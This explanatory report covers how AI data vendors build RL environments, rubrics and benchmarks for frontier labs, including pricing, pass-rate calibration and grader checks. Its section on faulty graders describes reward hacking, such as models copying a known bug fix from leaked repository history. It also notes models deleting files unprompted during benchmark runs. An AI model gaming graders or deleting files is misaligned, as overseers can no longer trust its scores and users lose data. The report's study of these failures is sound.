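# How data and evaluation companies influence where frontier AI models improve

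## What do AI data and evaluation companies sell, and who buys it?

AI data companies, also called data vendors, make and sell the material that AI developers use to train and test their models. Their main customers are the frontier labs, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. An order might be several thousand programming problems with automatic scoring, a working imitation of an office program, or a few months of work by a hundred lawyers. Surge AI, Mercor, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing are among the largest vendors.

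Many data vendors also produce evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that people can compare models.

Labs buy this material because they cannot download it. The first stage of training uses text from the internet, which every developer can collect, but no similar supply exists for the later stages. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a survey of the trade for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain that somebody has to build most of the tasks from scratch and that the work is slow.

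### How post-training works

Training a large language model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After pre-training, the model can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then shape its skills and behaviour through post-training, which uses most of what data vendors sell.

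The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, uses example answers. A person writes a request and a good response to it. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar responses more likely. Each example takes time to write, and the writer has to be able to produce a good answer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training strengthens the higher-scoring behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), contractors rate a chatbot's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and that second model then scores the chatbot's further attempts. ChatGPT got its conversational fluency this way. But people's preferences are a crude signal. *Feeding the machine*,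 a December 2025 feature in The Verge, gives the standard example: a model learns to tell users they have made an excellent point far more easily than it learns to check facts.

More recent RL scores attempts with a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, instead of a prediction of human taste. For a coding problem, the grader can run the code against a set of tests. One common procedure has the model attempt the same problem many times and compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose 16 of 64 attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. Training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all 64 attempts pass or all 64 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing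 from the problem. Whether a task is worth buying therefore depends on its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1 showed how much reinforcement learning could improve models in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Most professional work can't be checked this way. No test suite can establish that a legal brief is good, for example. Much of the data now being sold is meant to substitute for these automatic checks.

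### The products

The oldest product is labelled examples, such as a photograph with a box around each traffic cone or an exam question with an expert's worked solution. Preference ratings, which are used in RLHF, record which of two responses a person preferred and often why.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. OpenAI published rubrics with a medical benchmark, which has nearly 50,000 criteria in total. On a question about an unresponsive neighbour, a response earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and begin CPR, and is scored on 16 further criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that one can easily take ten hours or more, and people in the data industry said that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands for one training run. At ten hours each, even 10,000 rubrics would take fifty people a year of full-time work.

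An RL environment is the simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, distinguish the environment from the tasks inside it. The environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as clicking a button or running code, and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, the instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader might compare the result with a reference solution. One copy of an office program can hold hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often holds just one, because setting up another code repository is easy.

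Vendors also sell expert labour itself. They recruit, screen, pay and supervise contractors who design tasks, write model solutions and rubrics, or grade answers. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing older vendors offer is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire. Pay varies widely with skill. According to Contrary Research, which publishes studies of private companies for investors, Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work in August 2026, and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists.

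The other products these companies sell are tests, or evaluations, which are built much like RL environments. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded discussion among staff at Mechanize, a startup that makes both, the engineer Stephen Yang says each consists of a prompt, an environment and a grader. Scores from an RL environment directly change the model's weights, while researchers use scores from an evaluation to choose between training methods. A lab may test hundreds of intermediate versions of a model for each one it releases, mostly in private. The Mechanize staff say labs will pay more for each evaluation task than for each RL task, because they reuse evaluation tasks and need far fewer of them. RL is still the bigger business. An employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps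 10 or 20 to one.

The seller does not always know how a lab uses its product. A lab can use an environment for RL, keep it as a test, or collect the model's successful attempts and reuse them as example answers. When asked which of these their customers did, one founder said the question would be hard to answer.

Some organisations test models but are not data vendors. Commercial test providers such as Arena sell evaluations to developers. Arena also runs a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. Non-profits such as Epoch AI build benchmarks and publish the results as research. Government evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute examine models for risks to the public, including their usefulness in cyberattacks. Surge, Scale and Mercor, by contrast, sell training data and also publish benchmarks.

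### From image labels to practice environments

Crowdsourcing made the data-labelling business possible. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, thousands of people labelled pictures of dogs and cats for pennies, and the large image collections of the early 2010s were built from their work. Self-driving cars then created new demand, and Scale AI, founded in 2016, built a platform on which workers around the world drew boxes around stop signs in images.

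Chatbots meant that vendors needed workers with specialist knowledge, since it takes medical training, for example, to tell good medical advice from bad. Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020 after years of receiving badly labelled data at Google, Twitter and Facebook. Surge recruited workers more selectively than Scale, paid them better and charged customers more. OpenAI became a customer in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022.

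Several of the other large vendors began as recruiters. Turing placed software engineers with companies until 2022, when OpenAI asked it to help train a model to write code. Mercor launched in 2023 as an automated staffing agency. In early 2024 Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers, and when some of them complained about missed pay, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to sell to the labs directly. Handshake, a careers network for students and graduates, entered the market in early 2025. Demand for its services tripled overnight that June, when Meta bought 49% of Scale and rival labs moved their business to other vendors.

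The newest group of companies builds environments and never ran a labelling business. Mechanize, which sells software engineering tasks, announced its launch in April 2025 with the stated aim of automating all work. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35 such companies, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. The older vendors have also moved into environments. Surge had a division for them by September 2025, and in 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

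### Buyers and the size of the market

The most reliable recent figures are for Mercor. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported, based on Mercor's financial documents, that the company took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that (roughly $560 million) came from AI model developers. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

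These gross figures count everything customers pay, including the large part that Mercor passes on to its expert contractors (SiliconANGLE, 2025). About two-thirds goes to them, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. That would leave Mercor with roughly $200 million of the $614 million.

Annualised revenue, the figure vendors most like to publicise, also needs care because it is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor announced annualised revenue of $500 million in September 2025, but its revenue for that whole year was about $360 million, working back from The Information's figures. Its annualised revenue still grew from $75 million in February 2025, according to Contrary Research, to $2 billion by June 2026.

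Investors have also put money into these companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced on 10 November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Snorkel AI, which moved from annotation software into training data, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

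| Company | Latest revenue figure | Latest valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion annualised, gross (June 2026) | $20 billion (November 2026) | 茄子; Foody |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion (2024) | No outside investment | Contrary Research |
| Handshake | $1 billion annualised, gross, from AI data (2026) | $3.5 billion (January 2022) | Contrary Research |
| Scale AI | $870 million (2024) | $29 billion (June 2025) | Contrary Research |
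| micro1 | $500 million annualised, gross (August 2026) | $500 million (September 2025) | Contrary Research |
| Turing | About $300 million annualised | $2.2 billion (March 2025) | Contrary Research |

Estimates of the whole market vary widely. One market report cited by Contrary Research puts data labelling at $2.6 billion in 2026, but that can't cover the whole market if Mercor and Handshake alone have revenue running at $3 billion a year. The market analyst Sean Cai gave a figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each lab, in the talk behind AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), but didn't explain what it includes. The six companies in the table take in just under $6 billion a year from all their customers combined, so Cai's figure could be right only if the labs also spend very large sums elsewhere, perhaps on their own data teams. Investors and industry insiders told The Verge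 that the total for 2025 was roughly more than $10 billion, most of it from about five buyers. That estimate fits the vendors' revenues best, though gross revenue counts some money twice when one vendor hires through another, as Scale did through Mercor.

A few buyers account for most of the spending. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, an eighth of Surge's revenue. China's six largest AI labs also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor hopes to rely less on the labs by selling to other businesses that want to test and adapt models for their own work.

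Each large lab buys from several vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. Individual research teams drive the purchases at Google DeepMind. Cai estimates that each lab uses 20 to 30 vendors because labs doubt that any single supplier can maintain quality as volume grows. These are outsiders' estimates, and they may be compatible because Kourabi and Patel counted only environment companies. Labs also make data themselves, so they don't pay a vendor's margin and can keep their training priorities confidential.

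### What a task costs

Vendors rarely publish prices. The most useful account of them is Barber and Denain's, from January 2026. They spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, at environment startups, frontier labs and younger model developers. Four others sanity-checked the findings. The 18 anonymous respondents are not a representative sample, and those who sell environments have an interest in what buyers think the going rate is. Still, several respondents, including both buyers and sellers, gave roughly the same price range for a single task, $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000.

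Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One founder described contracts of seven figures or more, while a researcher at a younger developer had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. Prices vary more for environments than for tasks. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

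If a lab orders 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, it pays $1 million for them. It also pays for the computing to run them, which *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimated. The paper assumed that one attempt at a task would soon produce 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and priced them at $15 per million, the rate customers then paid for xAI's Grok 4. An attempt therefore costs $7.50. At 64 attempts per task, each task costs $480 in one training run and $2,400 if the lab uses it in five. Computing for the whole order then costs $2.4 million, compared with $1 million for the tasks.

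Erdil and colleagues conclude that labs should pay for quality, since a cheap task wastes the expensive computing used to run it. They founded Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks. Their estimate also depends heavily on the price of an attempt. They use the retail rate, arguing that a lab could have sold the same computing to customers, but a lab with spare capacity gives up much less. At $1 an attempt, the computing for each task costs $320, and the 1,000 tasks cost about three times as much to buy as to run. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still below that.

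An AI company as a whole spends far more on computing than on the data it buys. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that sum covers far more than RL.

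## How does a vendor find a model's weakness and turn it into training data?

A vendor, or the lab that hires it, first tests a model to find out what it does badly. The vendor then recruits people who know that kind of work, and they write tasks and scoring criteria aimed at the weakness. The vendor checks that the tasks are possible, hard enough and difficult to cheat on, then delivers them to the lab. The lab trains the model on them and tests it again.

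Labs keep their orders confidential, so the best public accounts of these steps come from benchmarks that vendors have published. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor made one for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software. It covers management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. A private order may skip some of the benchmark's checks, but Mercor hired from its usual pool of contractors, and the software that runs the benchmark also runs RL environments. The consulting tasks are therefore a reasonable guide to how a vendor would make training data for that profession.

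### Testing the model and sorting its failures

A test score alone isn't enough for a lab to decide what data to buy. If a model gets 60% on a writing test, its developers still need to know whether it misread the instructions, invented facts or just wrote badly, so somebody has to read the failures and sort them by type.

Scale AI sells a product called Scale Evaluation for finding a model's weaknesses. It launched in 2024, and Scale AI's *Advancing Frontier Model Evaluation* (2025) announced a larger version in April 2025. Human contributors review a model's responses and write a short explanation of the mistake in each poor one. Software groups similar explanations, and an AI model labels each group, which Scale calls an "error mode". In Scale's example, a contributor complains that the model ignored a request to write for people who speak English as a second language. The software groups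 this with similar complaints under the label "Failure to follow prose style instructions". The lab can then see how often each error mode occurs in each language, subject or type of prompt, and how the model compares with its earlier versions and its competitors.

The labels describe what people complained about, which may differ from the cause. A model might fail to follow a style instruction because it misunderstood the instruction or because it lost track of it halfway through a long answer. The two problems could need different training data.

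Scale Evaluation also recommends next steps, such as retraining the model on targeted data or delaying its release. Scale sells targeted data too, and it advertises its custom tests as "enabling precise improvements via new training data". Bing Liu, the company's head of research, told The Verge for *Feeding the machine* that developers use evaluations to see where their models are weak and need more data, and that Scale hopes they will then buy that data from Scale. This gives the company a financial interest in finding weaknesses, a conflict of interest shared by any vendor that sells both tests and the data to fix the weaknesses they reveal.

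There is little public evidence of how well this works. The 2025 announcement quotes an unnamed research lead at "a top-five frontier AI lab", who started with more than 10,000 human-reviewed test cases a week to check a model's ability in several languages. The lab then doubled the volume and added more languages. So at least one large lab found the testing worth paying for, but the research lead did not say whether the lab later bought training data from Scale or whether the model improved.

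Scale still sells the product, which now includes private test sets, expert raters and tests made to order. According to Contrary Research, its intended customers as of October 2025 included model developers, government bodies and other businesses. The company also builds public tests with governments, including one on Singapore law that Sehwag (2026) announced in November 2026 in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*. It covers 1,860 legal scenarios and measures, among other things, whether a model detects that it needs more facts. In *New Frontier of AI*, a 2026 conference talk, Scale AI presented evaluation and RL as a single problem because both now have to extend to work where answers are hard to check, such as strategic decision-making.

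### Mapping a profession

If tests show that a model is bad at consulting, the vendor has to break the field into narrower parts before anyone can write tasks. Mercor's Brendan Foody told The Verge that he would begin by listing all the industries a consulting company works in, then the types of consulting it does in each industry, then the reports and analyses a consultant might produce for each type. If there were twenty industries, ten types of consulting in each and ten kinds of report for each type, the list would have 2,000 combinations. Five tasks for each would mean 10,000 tasks, each with its own rubric.

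Before building APEX-Agents, Mercor also surveyed 227 professionals, including 77 consultants, about how they spend their time. The consultants spent 43.5% of their time on the job's core activities. Within that, the largest shares went to analysing numerical data (17.8%), preparing and giving presentations (15.1%) and talking to customers (10.4%).

Mercor's final tasks have a different balance. Of the 160 consulting tasks, 35 are scenario or sensitivity analyses, which calculate how a result changes when an assumption does, and 31 analyse surveys or interviews. Only five ask for a strategy recommendation. Eleven ask the model to produce or edit a file, and the rest ask for a written message. Across all 480 tasks in the benchmark, six involve making or editing a slide presentation, even though presentations were the consultants' second-largest core activity. A number in a message is much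 easier to grade than a set of slides, which probably explains the difference.

### Recruiting the experts

*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor selected people for an earlier benchmark, which covered consulting, banking, law and medicine. Mercor interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the best to take a one- to two-hour test in which they wrote prompts and rubrics. It preferred people who had labelled data before, since a good consultant may be bad at explaining in writing what makes a consulting report good. It dropped contributors whose later work was poor.

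APEX-Agents used 256 experts with an average of almost 13 years' experience, including former McKinsey and BCG consultants. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is harder. A researcher at a younger AI developer worried that contractors would use language models to write the tasks, which could leave the lab paying for material it could have generated itself. One researcher at such a developer told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of an AI coding tool can be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of the latest models.

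### Building the environment

For APEX-Agents, teams of experts acted out whole projects over five to ten days. In one, consultants from the fictional firm NorthPoint Strategy Partners planned an international expansion for a company called PureLife Wellness. One expert played the customer, and the others took roles such as partner and analyst. They sent emails, did research, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides.

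Everything they made became part of the environment. An average consulting project contains 165 files, and the model has to work out which ones it needs. The model can use nine applications, including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a tool for running code. Mercor switched off web search so that everyone runs the benchmark under the same conditions.

Vendors that copy commercial software also have to make the copy work. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that vendors tend to have AI write "a buggy website which isn't useful". If a button does nothing, a model can fail a task it would have completed in the real program. It could also learn a workaround that is useless anywhere else.

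### Writing tasks that models fail

Once a project was finished, the experts wrote between 8 and 20 tasks about it. Vidgen and colleagues estimate that a professional would need about 1.7 hours for the average consulting task. While writing, the experts could test a draft on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, see what the models got wrong and revise the task to make it harder. Reviewers then checked each task several times.

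This finds weaknesses one task at a time, but they are the weaknesses of the models the experts used. Those three models scored between 12% and 13% on the finished consulting tasks, while two other commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, scored 19% and 23%. The gap is weak evidence that the experts biased the tasks against the first three models by revising or dropping tasks those models could do. Grok 4, which the experts didn't use either, scored only 12%. GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-5, and GPT-5 tied for the top score in investment banking. A lab buying training data would want this bias if the vendor tested drafts on the lab's own model, but on a public leaderboard it would put some models at a disadvantage.

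### Writing rubrics

Consulting tasks in APEX-Agents have an average of 4.68 criteria, each a short statement that is either true or false of the model's output. The experts included only essential requirements, and an attempt has to meet all of them to pass. Mercor's earlier benchmark gave partial credit and used longer rubrics, with about 15 criteria for a consulting case and 18 for a medical one.

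Numerical answers make the clearest criteria. Bencheck and colleagues published a sample rubric for a task about buying a distributor of heating and cooling equipment. One criterion requires the response to calculate the investors' annual return as 29.79%, but accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09% so that a rounding difference doesn't count as a mistake.

Medical advice can rarely be checked against a single number, so experts write criteria for grading it. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, a medical benchmark it published with its rubrics, and the criteria cover 5,000 realistic conversations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A grading model decides which criteria a response meets, adds up the points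 and compares the total with the maximum possible.

For the question about an unresponsive neighbour, suppose advising CPR earns 10 points, checking for a pulse earns 7 and finding a defibrillator earns 5, while advising the user to wait until morning loses 8. A response that recommends CPR and a pulse check but also suggests waiting gets 10 + 7 − 8 = 9 points out of a possible 22, or 41%.

Negative criteria describe content that a response should avoid. Without them, a model could score well by mentioning everything that might be right. In a subset of 41,180 HealthBench criteria used by *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), about 30% are negative. Long answers can get an unfair advantage in other ways too. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, a related set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length because length can influence automatic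 grading.

Partial credit lets a response miss something vital and make up the points elsewhere. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten.

The wording of each criterion also matters. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes rules for writing medical rubrics. Each criterion must have a yes-or-no answer and describe a result, not the steps to reach it. It should be specific, so "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is better than "mentions the creatinine value" (creatinine is a measure of kidney function). For decisions that affect safety, one criterion should check that the response doesn't recommend something dangerous. When experts could reasonably dispute a conclusion, the criterion should test the reasoning instead.

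Experts can disagree even when criteria are carefully written. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians about whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly about borderline responses. Disagreement was more common when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, so vendors can reduce it somewhat by writing fuller questions. But ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, and Borgohain and Mariathas found no pattern in most of the rest. OpenAI's grading model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. Because the physicians disagree, it is hard to show that a grader has improved beyond that level.

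Criteria can also be wrong, and a lab that trained a model on a wrong criterion would teach it the mistake. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared 1,135 HealthBench Professional criteria with medical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the checking, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%, so some of those 28 may be correct.

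### Getting the difficulty right

A task that the model always passes or always fails is useless for RL. Between those extremes, the pass rate determines how large each adjustment is. Group-based RL, of which an algorithm called GRPO is the best-known example, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group, then divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the attempt's "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

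advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose one of 64 attempts succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The successful attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.016) ÷ 0.124, or about +7.9, and each failure's is (0 − 0.016) ÷ 0.124, or about −0.13. Training makes the successful attempt much more likely and each failed one slightly less likely.

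| Successes out of 64 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +7.9 | −0.13 |
| 16 | +1.7 | −0.58 |
| 32 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 45 | +0.65 | −1.5 |
| 64 | 0 | none |

On a hard task, all 64 attempts can easily fail. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, so the lab wastes its computing on more than a quarter of groups of 64. Using 128 attempts raises the chance to 92% but takes twice as much computing. If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, a group of 64 has a 6% chance of at least one success.

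These figures help explain what buyers ask for. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One person preferred a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest ones become learnable as the model improves. The same person suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A set of tasks is therefore useful only for a limited time, and the vendor has to calibrate the next set against a stronger model.

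A pass rate of 0% may also mean that a task is impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the reference answer is wrong. Vendors can check with a blind solve, in which another expert does the task without seeing the answer. Mercor did this for 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks and found a minor problem in 10% of them. It then corrected the same kinds of problems across the rest of the benchmark.

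Partial credit can make some tasks useful for training when they would otherwise be too hard. In eight attempts at each APEX-Agents task, GPT-5.2 failed every time on 60% of the tasks and passed every time on 11%. With groups of eight and all-or-nothing scoring, it could have learned only from the remaining 29%, where some attempts passed and others failed. Vidgen and colleagues suggest using the percentage of criteria met for training, so that an attempt that meets three out of five scores higher than one that meets none. The drawback is that the lab would be rewarding unfinished work.

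### Faulty graders and reward hacking

RL updates a model based only on its scores, so if a grader passes an attempt that didn't do the task, training encourages whatever the model did in that attempt. Getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

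In one programming example, a vendor takes a real code repository from a time when it contained a bug and asks the model to fix it. If the vendor forgets to remove the repository's later history, the model can look up the real programmers' fix and copy it. The copied code passes every test, and training makes the model more likely to look for the answer next time.

Graders can also check too little. If a grader for an email task checks only that the model sent an email, the model could pass with the wrong message or attachment. Aakash Sabharwal, Scale's vice-president of engineering, told The Verge that it is important to check more than one action.

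A faulty grader is more dangerous on difficult tasks. In the example with one success out of 64, the successful attempt had an advantage of +7.9. If that attempt was a hack, training strongly reinforces it, and the group has no legitimate success to reinforce instead. The model then uses the hack more often, so later groups may contain several hacked passes.

A grader can be very accurate and still cause this problem. Mercor uses a language model to grade APEX-Agents, and compared its decisions with 747 expert judgements. The model wrongly passed 7 of the 535 outputs that had failed a criterion, an error rate of 1.3%. That rate is low enough for ranking models whose scores differ by several points. But suppose a lab uses the same grader to train on a task with a single criterion, and only 2% of attempts succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts, 980 fail, and the grader passes about 13 of them along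 with the 20 that succeed, so about two in every five passes would be false.

This is close to a worst case, because when a model fails more than one of a task's criteria, the grader has to be wrong about each of them to pass it. Random mistakes do limited harm because they don't reward any particular behaviour. The greater danger is a mistake that a model can trigger repeatedly, for instance by stating a wrong figure very confidently. Mercor's comparison can't show how common those mistakes are, because it used outputs from models that had not trained against this grader.

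The simplest way for a vendor to check a grader is to have it grade correct answers written by experts. Mercor's grading model passed all 480 of these, which suggests it isn't too strict but doesn't show whether it is too lenient. To check for leniency, the vendor has to run models on the task many times and inspect the attempts that passed. When it finds a hack, it changes the grader or the environment and tries again. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

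Vendors also need to look for damage that the grading criteria don't cover. In 36 of the 30,720 APEX-Agents attempts, the model deleted files, though no task asked for it. Because the criteria cover only the essential parts of the requested output, a model could delete a colleague's spreadsheet and still pass. Training would then reward that attempt as much as one that deleted nothing.

When a reliable grader is too hard to build, a lab can use supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. Supervised fine-tuning needs only one good attempt at each task, which a person can check, while RL needs many attempts and a grader that can score all of them.

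### Delivery and retesting

Vendors often deliver an environment as a container, a package of the software and files needed to run it on the lab's computers. After training, the lab must check whether the weakness is gone. It needs a held-out test, made of questions kept out of training, because testing the model on its training tasks would partly measure its memory.

The two sets of questions also have to be equally difficult, or the lab has to measure the difference before training. Mercor's earlier benchmark has 400 private cases and another 100 that anyone can download. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, but GPT-5.1 scored 59.4% on the private cases and 48.2% on the public ones. A lab that trained GPT-5.1 on the public cases and then compared its original 48% on those with a 59% on the private ones might think it had gained 11 points when the model had not improved.

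Medical researchers have published a small-scale example of the whole cycle. *ClinAlign* (2026) trained models with rubrics, some drafted automatically and some revised by physicians, and then tested them on HealthBench. Even the version trained on automatic drafts scored higher than the original model. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning to write the kind of answer that rubrics reward. The result doesn't establish how much the training would help with other medical work.

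The retest also shows what the training made worse. For example, a model trained for weeks on consulting spreadsheets may now follow style instructions less reliably. Scale Evaluation's comparison tool is meant to reveal such regressions, and each one can lead to another order for training data.

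## Who chooses the targets, the lab or the vendor?

Labs usually choose the ability they want to improve, such as legal research or spreadsheet use. Vendors then make many of the smaller decisions that determine what a model learns, including which tasks count as legal research, who writes them and what earns a point. How much a vendor decides depends on the arrangement. A lab may specify the tasks and pay the vendor to produce them, the two may define the tasks together, or the vendor may build something on its own and then look for buyers.

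Contracts are confidential, so there are no public figures on how much money goes into each arrangement. The evidence comes mostly from labs' job advertisements, vendors' sales talks and people who have done the work.

### Orders specified by the lab

Anthropic advertised a job titled *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling*, at $350,000 to $850,000 a year, for someone to create RL environments for new capabilities. The engineer would identify valuable tasks, design the scoring, manage vendors and measure whether the model improved. Anthropic therefore expects its own staff to choose the target and check the result.

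OpenAI's job advertisements describe a similar division of work. In *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns*, the manager agrees with researchers on what data to collect and how to measure success, then leaves much of the daily operations to vendors and other managers. In *Program Manager, Foundations Data and Operations*, the manager sets priorities for acquiring data and turns research goals into technical requirements. Job advertisements show how a company wants to divide the work, but the division may be looser in practice.

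Mercor's Brendan Foody described the vendor's side in a mid-2026 talk, which Sequoia Capital published as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. In the most common deal, a customer likes a certain type of task and pays a fixed price, for example $2,000, for each additional one. Foody gave a price range of $50 to $10,000 and said some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, that would be $100 million a month from one lab, or about 60% of Mercor's monthly revenue in June 2026, so orders that large must be rare or consist of cheaper tasks.

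Some labs also specify the format. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires vendors to use particular software frameworks in most domains, and that it gives some new vendors tips on building environments. OpenAI has an internal platform called Feather for processing contractors' work. Cai writes in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that some labs build the environment themselves and ask the vendor only for records of how people reason through a task. The vendor then has much less to decide.

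The people who write the tasks may not know what the tasks are for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language account of data workers, describes a writer with the pseudonym Katya who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Managers called the customer "the client" and did not tell Katya the project's purpose. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. The customer probably made that decision, since Mercor had little reason to end paid work. But being able to end a project does not mean controlling its contents, and Katya's group was writing the criteria.

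### In-house data teams

Labs employ their own data staff to write orders, check deliveries and sometimes take over the vendor's work. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. xAI has advertised for its own "AI tutors" since it launched. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing".

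Anthropic has advertised for a *Data Operations Manager* to run the whole data pipeline, "from requirements to production". Its advertisement for a *Technical Program Manager, RL Environments* calls RL environments "the foundation of how Claude learns new capabilities". A company that believes this has good reason not to let suppliers decide what goes into those environments.

Chinese developers are doing the same. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that ByteDance has merged several purchasing and quality-checking teams into one top-level department, and quotes an insider's estimate that 90% of DeepSeek's researchers work on data. A researcher described another team that divided its model's work into a tree of more than 20 basic abilities and 80 or 90 specialised uses. The team added data for each branch, then ran experiments to see which abilities had improved. A lab that works this way can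 identify its model's weaknesses without a vendor, though it still needs lawyers and accountants to write tasks.

A vendor's influence also depends on who holds the budget inside a lab. The Information reported that individual teams or researchers often make their own deals at labs such as Anthropic, while a central data team manages vendors at OpenAI. A vendor with a new idea probably has a better chance when it can approach many researchers separately. But central purchasing evidently still leaves room for persuasion. Cai wrote in early 2026 that the researchers most open to being taught what to buy were concentrated at OpenAI, where many treated data purchases as research projects.

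Labs have most of the bargaining power. A lab with 20 or 30 suppliers can easily drop one, but Mercor gets about 91% of its revenue from model developers, so losing a large developer would hurt it. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects that share to fall below a third by 2030.

### Targets that labs and vendors define together

Turing says labs want help deciding what to improve. Its chief executive, Siddharth (2025), wrote in *Turing Is Switzerland* that labs consistently ask the company to "help identify model gaps and share insights". This is a vendor's claim in a sales pitch. Siddharth published it the same month Meta invested in Scale, when Meta's rivals were looking for new suppliers, and ended the piece by inviting those labs to talk.

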